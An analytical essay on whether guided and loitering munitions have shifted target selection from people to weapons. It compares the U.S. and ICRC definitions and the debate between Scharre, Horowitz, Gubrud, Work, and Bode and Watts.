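# Whether successive generations of weapons are taking target selection away from people

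## How a weapon's target is chosen

A guided weapon is a bomb, missile, torpedo or drone that can correct its course after launch. One of the first was the German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Engineers have since automated many more parts of an attack. Software now picks objects out of radar and camera data, ranks them, times the shot and guides the weapon through its final approach.

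Specialists disagree about whether machines have also taken over target selection, which means deciding which specific object, person or group of objects to attack. Automation means a machine performing any task, including target selection, without human input. The Wren torpedo automated steering, but the submarine's crew still had to find a ship and aim at it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a submarine firing Wrens blindly into the ocean would only have wasted torpedoes.

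The phrase "more autonomous" can describe a weapon that picks what to hit, but also a drone that finds its own way round a hill or a missile with a better camera. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that defense contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

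### The steps of an attack

Scharre and Horowitz list about ten tasks that go into an attack. Boulanin's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2016) has a shorter list, and military planners often describe the chain as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Six steps are enough to follow who does what: detect, identify, select, decide to fire, steer, and detonate.

Detection is noticing that something is there. A lookout or a drone pilot watching a video feed can do it, and so can radar, sonar and heat sensors, which can then track the object as it moves.

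Identification means working out what the object is. A person does this by looking at an image or by weighing indirect signs such as speed and height. A machine uses automatic target recognition, software that compares patterns in the sensor data with stored examples to classify the object as a particular type of target. The software makes different mistakes from a person. Boulanin cites an experiment in which a vision program relabeled a lion as a library after the photograph was changed too slightly for the human eye to notice.

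The next step is selecting a particular target, such as one tank rather than another. A person can do this by marking a vehicle on a screen or naming a formation on a map, and a machine can do it by rule, for instance by attacking the first object that matches a stored description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls such a description a "target profile". A weapon "selects" only in the sense that its sensors and software determine which object the warhead hits. Scharre and Horowitz reserve the word "decision" for people to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

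The person who selects a target may not be the one who decides to fire on it. According to Outlook India (2026), the Israeli military says that its analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Machines can take over part of the decision to fire by calculating when to shoot, or all of it, as air defence systems do when they fire on an incoming rocket.

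After launch, an operator can steer a weapon to its target by guiding a missile by wire or flying a drone by hand. A homing munition steers itself onto the target using its own sensor. Some weapons combine both methods. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small armed drone, for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. Terminal guidance (automatic steering over the last part of the flight) could then follow the selected target even if the radio link failed.

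Detonation is usually automatic, which matters little in most weapons because the target has already been identified, selected and fired on by then. In a landmine, however, a very simple switch does all of this as well as detonating the mine. Boulanin writes its single rule as: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate.

In an air-to-air missile attack, a person can still select the target while machines perform many of the other steps. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer finds the aircraft by radar and identifies it as a potential target. The pilot has no picture of it and relies on its height, its speed, its response to an electronic identification signal and a sense of the wider situation. If the pilot decides to attack, the missile steers itself and nobody can call it back. Detection, most of the identification,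 steering and detonation are automatic, but the pilot chooses the aircraft or group of aircraft to attack. The quality of that choice depends heavily on the computer's data, which the pilot has little means of checking.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe a person as being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The labels apply to any task, so they mean little until someone names the task. Scharre and Horowitz apply them to selecting and attacking specific targets:

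- With a human in the loop, a person has chosen the specific target or group of targets that the weapon attacks.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and no person can intervene.

A human can be in the loop without being able to steer the weapon or recall it. The pilot in the example above selects the target but does not steer the weapon. Much of the confusion about "fire and forget" missiles comes from using "in the loop" for both target selection and steering.

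The standard examples of a human on the loop are defensive systems such as the American Aegis on ships and Patriot on land. Incoming missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, so the crew sets rules in advance and supervises. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may not be able to prevent a wrong engagement, only to stop the system from continuing. The ICRC (2019) treats supervision and the ability to deactivate as a bare minimum, and wants designs that allow "meaningful, timely" intervention. The category therefore ranges from systems whose crew can veto an engagement to systems whose crew can do little more than switch them off.

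The Israeli Harpy is the usual example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that can stay in the air over an area before it attacks. The Harpy flies a search pattern and dives into any radar transmitter that fits its criteria. With other loitering munitions, a person chooses the target, so the term alone does not show whether a human makes the choice.

Official usage can be looser than the definition above. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a revised American targeting doctrine that describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". A soldier who launches a Harpy initiates an action but does not choose which radar it hits, so under the narrower definition that soldier is not in the loop for target selection.

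### Three ways to be more autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people mean by autonomy, and treat them as independent dimensions.

The labels "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe the relation between operator and machine. In the first case the machine stops and waits for a person, in the second it runs under supervision, and in the third it runs alone.

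Machines can be classified by how complex their workings are. A toaster and a mechanical thermostat are "automatic". A programmable thermostat, which follows more elaborate rules, is "automated". Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by reading the code. The boundaries are vague, and experts disagree about where a given machine belongs.

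Machines also differ in the task they perform. A mine and a toaster both rely on simple switches and run without human input once someone has set them, but they do different jobs. A self-driving car may handle the whole journey, but a passenger still picks the destination.

A weapon can become more complex without taking the choice of target away from a person. Suppose a captain fires an anti-ship missile at a particular frigate, and the missile homes in on the frigate's radar reflection. If the makers give later missiles a seeker (the sensor in the nose that finds and follows the target) with recognition software that can tell the frigate from a decoy, the missile still does the same job after launch. The captain still chooses the frigate and has the same control over the missile as before. Scharre and Horowitz argue more generally that a weapon remains semi-autonomous if it uses target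 recognition to make sure it hits only what a person picked.

The other dimensions can also change independently. If the makers remove a data link that let the captain abort the attack, the captain loses control in flight, and the missile becomes, if anything, simpler. If they automate a task that a human planner used to do, such as choosing a route around air defences, the captain still picks the ship. They could also keep the old, crude seeker, add fuel, and send the missile to patrol a stretch of sea and strike the first ship it detects. This last change moves target selection to the weapon without improving its software. Scharre and Horowitz note that the sensor and algorithm in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in an ordinary guided munition.

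These three dimensions are independent in principle but can be related in practice. Boulanin, who also uses them, observes that technology developed for navigation or for coordination between machines may also improve targeting. Better recognition software makes it easier for a military to let a weapon choose its targets, if it wants to. A weapon's sophistication is therefore weak evidence either way about who selects its targets. Boulanin prefers to examine autonomy function by function. Lundgren and Wood (2026) do the same in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reasoning that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer problems than one that finds the target itself.

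### Locations, signatures and lock-on

Guided weapons find their way to a target by two broad methods, and each leaves a different amount for the weapon to settle.

Some weapons fly to a location that a person has picked, so they have nothing to select. A GPS-guided bomb goes to a set of coordinates, many cruise missiles steer by comparing the ground below with an onboard map, and a laser-guided bomb heads for the spot that an aircraft or troops on the ground illuminate. The weakness is that the weapon goes to the chosen point whatever is there when it arrives. A cruise missile can be in the air for several hours, so the people who launch it usually judge the strike by the nature of the target and the likely harm around it, without a live view.

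Other weapons home on a signature, a feature of the target that a sensor can detect. A passive sensor detects noise, heat or radio emissions. An active one sends out a signal, such as a radar pulse, and detects the reflection. These weapons can hit things that move, so they must tell the target from its surroundings, and it matters a great deal when they do this.

In lock-on before launch, the seeker fixes on the target before the weapon leaves the aircraft or launcher, so the operator knows which object the seeker is following.

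In lock-on after launch, the weapon's sensor finds the target only once the weapon is in flight. Crews use this mode when the target is beyond the seeker's range at launch. An air-to-air missile in this mode carries no data about the specific aircraft the pilot chose. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes on something that meets its parameters. Only the direction and timing of its flight, its narrow field of view and its short search time limit it to the pilot's choice. Engineers call the space in which the seeker can find a target the "acquisition basket". The missile attacks the chosen aircraft if no other is in the basket, but if another strays in, the missile may attack that one, which nobody selected.

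Scharre and Horowitz argue that short flights keep this risk small, and they compare two weapons that both home in on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A crew can launch the Harpy with no particular radar in mind, but must fire the HARM at a radar it already knows about, because the missile would otherwise run out of fuel before finding one.

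That account of the HARM is persuasive, but it depends on a physical limit rather than on the seeker. A homing missile with more fuel and a wider field of view can be useful without a known target, and then only the crew's procedures ensure that a person selects the target.

### The American and Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. That includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the department calls operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator." It may detect, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself, as long as the operator still decides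 which targets to attack.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person launches or activates the weapon, which strikes when sensor readings match a generalized target profile. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know," the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike.

The two definitions are close enough that Lundgren and Wood treat them as a single "standard view". A UN expert group settled on similar wording in 2026 but added that the attack results in loss of life. Differences appear when one applies the definitions to particular weapons, and most of them depend on what counts as a "specific" target.

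The sensor-fuzed weapon scatters several smaller munitions, each with its own seeker, over a column of tanks. The directive allows an operator to select a group of targets, and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. A crew that aims the weapon at a known formation has therefore selected the target, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. Its classification is less clear under the ICRC's wording, because the crew chose the formation but sensors and a stored profile determined which vehicles the munitions struck. If "specific target" means the individual tank, the weapon is autonomous.

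The definitions also differ on missiles that lock on after launch. The American directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's basket. The ICRC's test depends on what the user chose and knew. It is easy to argue that a person chose the target when the missile is fired at a lone ship in empty water, and harder when it is fired toward a crowded strait. Boulanin lists guided missiles such as the British Brimstone and the Swedish RBS 15 among weapons that "select and engage targets without direct human involvement", though the directive could class them as semi-autonomous.

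Mines are the plainest case. They fit the ICRC's wording well, since a person lays the mine, a sensor sets it off, and the person does not know who or what will trigger it. The directive, however, excludes mines from its scope. Lundgren and Wood count landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles under the standard view, but object that such a wide category is of little use for most purposes.

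The American term "specific target group" is also imprecise. Under the directive, a group can't be a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, but there is no limit on how large or scattered it may be. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have dispersed to take cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether drones that hunt the tanks down one at a time are still attacking the group the commander selected. This question will come up more often as the time between the choice and the strike increases.

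### Two tests

Because the labels are this unsteady, it is more useful to ask two separate questions about each new generation of a weapon.

Automation has grown between an old weapon and a new one if a machine now performs a task in the attack that a person used to perform, even if the task is only steering or route planning. Makers' descriptions and technical manuals usually contain enough information to determine whether this has happened.

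Whether a person or the weapon selected the target depends on what the person had picked out by the last human decision before impact. If it was the object that the weapon hit, or a bounded group that included it, the person selected the target. If it was only an area and a type of object, the weapon selected it. Target selection has moved when the answer changes from one generation of weapons to the next, and it can move toward people as well as away from them.

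The second test is harder to apply, because it depends on how a military uses a weapon as well as what the weapon can do. Anduril, an American manufacturer, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must approve each attack. Settling such a case requires knowing more than the seeker's capabilities and the sales literature can show, including how long the weapon can search and over what area, whether a working link lets a person redirect it, and what orders its crew has. Much of this information is secret. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, and where it does not, the second test has no firm answer.

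## The view that people still choose the targets

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz have made the fullest case that people kept choosing the targets while machines took over other parts of the attack. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, later oversaw the office that rewrote it. Their 2015 paper appeared while diplomats in Geneva were discussing autonomous weapons and campaigners were calling for a ban on "killer robots".

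Scharre and Horowitz worried that a loosely worded ban would cover weapons that militaries have used for decades. They argued that a weapon raises no substantially new problem if it uses automation to hit a target a person has chosen, because people have fought with such weapons for more than seventy years.

### The argument from the Wren torpedo

The argument begins with how crews used the first homing weapons. The crew of a German submarine patrolled until they found an enemy ship, and only then fired a Wren torpedo. Until its microphones switched on, the torpedo behaved like any unguided projectile, and Scharre and Horowitz compare it to a rock or an arrow. After that, it corrected the crew's aim, so they could hit the ship they had aimed at even if they had slightly misjudged its course.

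On Scharre and Horowitz's account, a crew can lose all control of a weapon at launch and still have chosen its target. Critics often object that homing missiles cannot be recalled, and Scharre and Horowitz answer that this was also true of slingstones. Only recent weapons with communications links have let people redirect a shot, and armies have attacked places they could not see since at least the catapult.

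The decision that counts comes at launch, when the person who fires a guided weapon knows which target or group of targets it is meant to hit and has consciously decided to destroy it. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes Scharre's comparison of a homing missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The officer picks the suspect but leaves the path to the dog, an arrangement Scharre calls "limited autonomy". The comparison also suggests that a missile could hit the wrong target, as a dog can catch the wrong person.

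Scharre and Horowitz extend the same reasoning to future weapons with more advanced software. They think a missile may one day recognise one particular tank, ship or aircraft by its unique signature, and so follow a person's choice of target more closely. They suggest dropping the word "autonomy" and speaking of "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons.

For seventy years, crews used homing weapons against targets they had already found, but that doesn't show they will use longer-ranged weapons the same way. The conclusion holds for any new weapon whose user picks the specific target, and one has to check each weapon to see whether that is so.

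### Precision and control

Scharre and Horowitz also claim that guided weapons have increased human control over the use of force. Before guidance, crews chose targets but mostly hit something else. Robert Work, U.S. deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, reports in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War had a "circular error probable" of 3,300 feet. This means that half of them landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aim point. The Army Air Corps sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to improve the odds of hitting the target at all. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average, whatever the range.

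A crew with guided bombs can choose one building, or even one floor of it, and expect to hit it, whereas a wartime bomber crew aiming at a factory could destroy a street of houses that nobody had chosen. In a 2014 article for Politico, Scharre and Horowitz credit precision weapons with having "dramatically reduced civilian casualties" over six decades. They add that some human rights groups think dropping unguided bombs on a city when guided ones are available could be a war crime.

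This is a good argument about weapons that people aim, because they now hit the chosen object much more often. But a weapon can be precise even when no person chose its target. The Harpy, for example, dives onto a single radar transmitter that no person picked.

A precise weapon can still be aimed at the wrong target. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused. People made most of those mistakes, and he concludes that software should do more of the identifying. That might well save lives, but it would also make the person choosing the target more dependent on the software.

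### Why a HARM needs a known target and a Harpy does not

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish homing munitions from loitering munitions by how long a weapon can search and how much ground it can cover. They use "loitering munition" only for models that find their own targets. They cannot base the distinction on the seeker, because in both kinds it may recognise only a general class of target.

Scharre and Horowitz make this point by comparing the HARM missile, which is in the air for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can stay up for 2.7 hours. The Harpy's range is less than six times the HARM's, but its flight lasts 36 times as long. Both times are rough because they are calculated by dividing maximum range by top speed. A Harpy that flies more slowly stays up for longer, and a HARM does not hold its top speed all the way, but the gap is far too wide for either correction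 to matter.

A HARM's flight is so short that the missile is useless unless the crew knows of a radar, and roughly where it is, before firing. The missile flies in one direction and can home only on a radar that is transmitting within its seeker's field of view. If there isn't one, it doesn't have the fuel to search elsewhere or wait for a radar to come on. A Harpy can make another pass if it finds nothing on the first, so its crew needs to know only that radars of a certain kind may be operating somewhere in the area.

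"Useless" here means wasteful. A crew could fire a HARM without a known target, and in a region full of radars it might hit one. Scharre and Horowitz infer that crews don't do this because it would probably waste the missile. The inference is sound for an expensive missile, or for a submarine with only a few torpedoes. It is weaker for cheap weapons, and Work expects militaries to attack with swarms of small, low-cost munitions. A commander who has hundreds of them can accept losing some that find no target.

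Whether a person chooses a torpedo's target depends on how the torpedo is used. When a submarine crew fires one at a ship they have found, it homes in on the target they chose. In an encapsulated torpedo mine, the torpedo sits in a capsule under the sea until a sensor detects a passing vessel, then leaves the capsule and homes in on that vessel. Scharre and Horowitz say that such a mine is in effect selecting its own targets, and they group it with loitering munitions. Russia and China had one, the PMK-2, in service in 2015.

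The retired American version, CAPTOR, listened only for submarines. Work rates its risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at those depths and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. That is a reason to think CAPTOR was fairly safe, but it doesn't mean that a person chose which submarine to attack.

### Weapons released against a chosen group

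A person chooses the group of vehicles that a sensor-fuzed weapon attacks, but the weapon picks the individual vehicles itself. Work calls such weapons two-stage munitions. The American CBU-105 bomb guides itself to the group and releases 40 small munitions called "skeets", each with laser and infrared sensors. U.S. forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The U.S. Army also designed a missile to carry six tank-hunting submunitions as far as 190 miles, but never fielded it.

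Work uses "select" both for a person's choice of a group and for each skeet's choice of a vehicle within it. He says American forces handed the second choice to weapons decades ago, particularly for targets that crews cannot see. He still calls the CBU-105 semi-autonomous, because Pentagon policy accepts the choice of a specific group as a human selection. Some readers of the policy say the weapon violates it because no operator selected the individual vehicles. Work replies that once a person has approved an attack on a group, the weapon may destroy anything in that group on its own.

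Scharre and Horowitz use their argument about flight time to defend the same classification. The skeets cannot search an area several kilometres across, so a crew that doesn't know where the tanks are gains nothing by releasing them. Work thanks both men for comments on his draft, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

Work also objects to closer supervision on practical grounds. The skeets strike within seconds of release, so having a human check each one would take 40 operators, one per skeet, a level of supervision nobody has demanded even for unguided weapons.

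The comparison with unguided weapons helps his case. A gunner who shells a column of tanks also chooses the column, and chance determines which tanks the shells hit. With skeets, sensors determine that instead, so the gunner loses no choice that gunners used to have. The errors differ, though, because a stray shell lands at random, while a skeet steers toward whatever its sensors match and may directly hit a civilian vehicle that resembles a tank to those sensors.

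The most accurate description is that a person selects the group and the weapon selects the vehicles within it. The more tightly the person's choice confines the weapon, the more it determines what the weapon attacks. Work gives the best coverage of one CBU-105 as 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. If the crew has just seen a tank column in an area that small, there is little else for the skeets to find.

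### Whether homing is selecting

A missile test set off the sharpest exchange over the 2015 argument. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described an experimental anti-ship missile that cut contact with its operators halfway through its flight and then "decided which of three ships to attack". Over the following months, Mark Gubrud, who supports a treaty against autonomous weapons, argued with Scharre and Horowitz about such missiles.

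Gubrud (2015) maintains that a seeker makes decisions in every sense that matters to an engineer. He describes an anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel. Its antenna collects radar reflections and its lens focuses infrared light on a sensor. The signals change with the angle of approach, and weather or enemy countermeasures may degrade them. The onboard computer compares the signals with its database and scores how well the vessel matches. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they required complete certainty the missile would never attack, so they have to accept some chance of hitting a cruise liner instead of a cruiser.

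On this view, the "specific target" that a distant person selected is only an idea by the time the missile arrives. The missile can aim only at sensor images, and something has to determine whether an image shows the ship the person had in mind.

Gubrud proposes a simpler test, "autonomy without mystery", under which a system is autonomous if it operates without further human intervention. If the system hits what its user intended, he argues, that shows only that it hasn't malfunctioned yet. Many existing missiles that lock on after launch would count as autonomous by this test.

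Scharre and Horowitz reply that if homing amounts to selecting, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud accepts that they have existed that long, but says the fuss is about future weapons and that a treaty could list the older types it permits. This is convincing because a definition can cover old weapons without requiring a ban on them. Scharre and Horowitz assume that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, and so treat any definition that covers many existing weapons as almost certainly wrong. That may be a sensible way to draft a treaty, but it is not evidence about who selects a homing missile's target.

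Their better reply is that one has to examine a weapon's doctrine and procedures as well as its seeker, because crews rely on those procedures to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. They also reworded the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon so that it refers to targets "a human has decided are to be engaged". Gubrud thinks the new wording changes little. He writes that even the Terminator could qualify as semi-autonomous if it is enough for a person to nominate the target.

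Both sides are partly right. Suppose a crew fires at a frigate, and the frigate is the only vessel in the seeker's view. The software still has to determine whether the object is a valid target, so Gubrud is right that a machine makes the last classification. But the software has no second ship to choose, so the missile can only hit the crew's frigate or hit nothing. If three ships are in view, the software also determines which one the missile hits, and the crew's earlier choice may no longer determine the target. The case is harder if a fishing boat has taken the frigate's place, because the missile has only one object in view and the crew didn't choose it. Whether the missile attacks the boat then depends entirely on the software's classification.

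Homing therefore counts as target selection when the seeker could plausibly lock on to something other than what the person chose. The procedures that Scharre and Horowitz describe are meant to prevent that.

Gubrud also raises questions that the Pentagon's wording left open. Can a person select a target by its type, location or behaviour? If a weapon finds a group of targets and can attack only some of them, how does it rank them? He suspects the answers will become more permissive as the technology improves.

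### What happens as the search area grows

The reply about procedures works well for short flights, but it weakens quickly as flights get longer if the target is moving. Suppose a crew fires at a frigate that can travel at 55 kilometres an hour, and nobody updates the missile afterwards. The frigate can be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the crew last located it, an area of π × (speed × time)².

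The HARM flies for four and a half minutes, after which the radius is about 4 kilometres and the area about 53 square kilometres. The Harpy flies for 2.7 hours, after which the radius is about 149 kilometres and the area about 69,000 square kilometres. The Harpy's flight time is 36 times as long as the HARM's, and the area is roughly 1,300 times as large.

Suppose one other ship per 10,000 square kilometres of sea fits the missile's stored description. The small circle contains on average 0.005 of these ships, so the missile will almost certainly hit the frigate or nothing. The large circle contains about seven, so a missile that attacks the first match it finds there is more likely to hit one of them than the ship the crew chose. The crew had a specific target in mind both times, and the seeker could be the same.

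If the missile could distinguish this particular frigate from all other ships, the other seven would no longer match, and the crew's choice would hold even if the missile searched a wide area. This is Scharre and Horowitz's strongest point about advanced software. Software that recognises only a class of warship does not have this effect, however reliable it is. A data link would also help, by letting a person correct the missile's information before it searches.

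Procedures alone cannot do as much. A pilot can check that one enemy aircraft will be in a small patch of sky a minute from now, but nobody can know which ships will be within 149 kilometres of a point nearly three hours later.

People who hold this view also class some weapons as autonomous even though a person chose the target, so that choice evidently doesn't settle the classification by itself. A crew fired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s at an enemy ship, and if the missile found nothing on arrival, it searched the area the ship could have reached. Work classes it as autonomous, and Scharre and Horowitz list it as a loitering munition. The U.S. Navy's newer Long Range Anti-Ship Missile counts as semi-autonomous, although NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* describes it as able to find specific targets from "less-precise target cueing data".

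American officials have worried about search area before. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small cruise missile that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for anything in its target library. That is more than 2,000 times the area that one CBU-105 covers, and the missile could search an even larger area if it flew a shorter distance first. Work says that developers tested it successfully but defense leaders refused to field it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the area or duration of the search increased.

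Scharre and Horowitz give no figure for the line between a homing munition and an autonomous weapon. They call a homing munition's freedom of movement "fairly constrained". *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016) describes an autonomous weapon as free to select its own targets "over a wide area". HARM and Harpy differ enough that even a vague line separates them. A missile that searches for 20 minutes is harder to classify, and a manufacturer could lengthen the search a little with each new version without anyone noticing when people stopped choosing the target.

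### Choosing a target or deciding to launch

In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) also defends autonomous munitions with an argument that does not depend on a person having chosen the target. He divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms such as ships and aircraft that carry munitions, and systems that plan whole operations, and he thinks concerns about munitions "may be overstated". A person still launches each munition and judges whether the attack is necessary, presumably with enough information, so he sees no significant ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet. He expects militaries to avoid autonomous munitions unless they clearly outperform the alternatives, because commanders want weapons they can control.

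He applies this even to the Harpy. He concedes that a Harpy will destroy a radar on a school as readily as one on a military base, but says its simple rule makes it predictable. Predictability may be a reason to tolerate the weapon, but it does not show that a person chose the radar, and the 2015 paper says that the Harpy's operator did not choose it.

Horowitz worries more about platforms. He imagines a version of the American Reaper drone that could fly around the world after activation, look for particular people or groups and fire missiles at them. He argues that the more a machine has to sort targets, the more ways it can fail. His one exception among munitions is cruise missiles that could loiter for days and attack particular individuals or ships that met certain criteria. He also admits that "select and engage" is hard to define, since the homing weapons of the Second World War would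 count as autonomous under a broad reading.

By 2026, Horowitz was emphasizing responsibility. When Schneider interviewed him in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* about what militaries already use, he described a pilot who fires a missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. The missile later switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects, even if that radar is on a hospital. No one supervises the missile after launch. Horowitz said this has been the status quo since the 1980s.

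Horowitz then described a loitering munition that flies to an area and runs an image classifier on one object after another until it finds a Russian tank, which it destroys. Nobody has picked that particular tank, but he defends the weapon on the grounds that a trained person launches it and a commander remains accountable for the result. If such a weapon hits its targets more reliably than a tired 18-year-old would, he finds the ethical case against it unpersuasive. He worries more about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much when planning operations.

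A commander can be fully accountable for an attack on a tank that software selected. So someone could accept everything Horowitz said in 2026 and still conclude that target selection has moved to the weapon.

Scharre has become more doubtful that people will keep choosing the targets. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that most of the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control, and that many American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. But he compared military automation to the gradual arrival of self-driving cars. Militaries are automating the work of finding, processing and attacking targets one task at a time, and he could see this leading to people no longer making the choice.

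He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years and wider use within perhaps 15 to 20. Even then, he thought, some swarms might still strike only targets people had approved. He saw "strong competitive pressures to take humans out of the loop", at least in some kinds of fighting. He also described an autonomous weapon as one "making its own decisions", a phrase he and Horowitz had carefully avoided in 2015.

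In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre argues that the United States is losing its technological lead as drones and artificial intelligence transform warfare, and that rivals will overtake it if the Pentagon adapts too slowly. The essay opens with the war between the United States and Iran earlier that year, in which Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones despite more than 13,000 American strikes. A military could adapt as he urges and still have people choose every target. But a military that fears falling behind has a reason to remove any human step that slows it down, and in his 2025 interview Scharre warned that competition over speed might push militaries to do so even if they don't want to.

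## The view that people are losing the choice

Critics of automated weapons make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that weapons increasingly select targets themselves, so nobody picks the object that the warhead hits. The other is that a person still approves each target but no longer makes a real judgement, and just accepts what the software proposes.

The two claims need different evidence. A drone that attacks without human approval is evidence that weapons select targets. A commander who signs off dozens of targets an hour from a software-generated list may be giving only nominal approval, even if every missile goes where the commander sent it. The remedies also differ. More staff and better training might make a commander's approval more than nominal, but they can't help when the weapon attacks without approval.

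### Searching a wider area for longer

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2023) examine 24 loitering munitions and make the fullest case that weapons are taking over the choice of targets. They start from what an operator knows about where and when a particular attack will happen, and against whom.

They divide this knowledge into two parts. The "situational" part depends on limits on where and how long the weapon operates. The "decision-making" part depends on how closely a person supervises the weapon and whether that person understands what could match its target profile, including things nobody meant to attack. Longer range and endurance weaken the situational part, so the operator has little more than the profile to rely on.

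The anti-armour and anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts surveyed can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. They conclude that a strike might occur anywhere within a radius of up to 50 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 7,900 square kilometres, more than 100,000 times the area that one CBU-105 bomb covers. This comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because range measures how far a weapon can fly, not how much ground it can search. An operator can also confine the search to a small part of the circle. But even one per cent of it is 79 square kilometres, which is too much ground for a crew to know well.

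A separate problem is that conditions can change after launch. A road that was empty may be full of civilians an hour later, and a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile will not adjust for this unless someone is watching.

The targets of loitering munitions have also changed. Early models searched for radar transmitters, and some later ones are meant for use against people. Bode and Watts argue that a target profile works better for an armoured vehicle, which is unlikely to be in civilian use, than for a person, whose legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but may look much the same to a sensor. An operator who knows the profile therefore knows less about the eventual victim when the profile describes people.

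Much of this argument depends on whether a person approves the attack after the weapon has found something. Bode and Watts report that manufacturers generally advertise their weapons as requiring approval, and they concede that the autonomous modes appear only "latent", meaning that the weapon may be able to attack without approval but a person still has to authorise the strike. In that case the operator doesn't know the target at launch but sees it on a video feed before the attack. Because the operator approves an attack on a specific object, a person has selected the target, however wide the search was. An operator with a clear picture may even know more about the target than a pilot who fires a HARM missile at a radar and cannot call it back.

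Bode and Watts answer that a military with a latent capability may eventually use it. They cite a Ukrainian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, who said in 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". His remark does not establish whether the robots selected targets. Bode and Watts also argue that an operator under fire may accept whatever the weapon proposes. That may well be true, but such an operator is still approving the targets, even if with little scrutiny.

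### Campaigners' versions of the argument

In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) begin with older defensive guns such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles. They think these guns raise far fewer concerns because they stay in one place, their users are beside them, and they fire only at simple targets in the sky. Newer weapons can lack all three safeguards.

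Kayser and Pletsch share the concern about search area and time, but concentrate on complex recognition software and on swarms, which are groups of cooperating weapons. Complex software can leave users unsure which features of an object will trigger an attack. Limiting the search, even to one field for five minutes, does not remove that uncertainty. Kayser and Pletsch want users to understand what triggers the weapon, know what is in the area, and be able to restrict the weapon's duration, location and targets. Some existing weapons already require users to set limits for each mission, while others offer preset modes. The user of a long-range weapon can therefore have a good deal of control or very little, depending on the settings.

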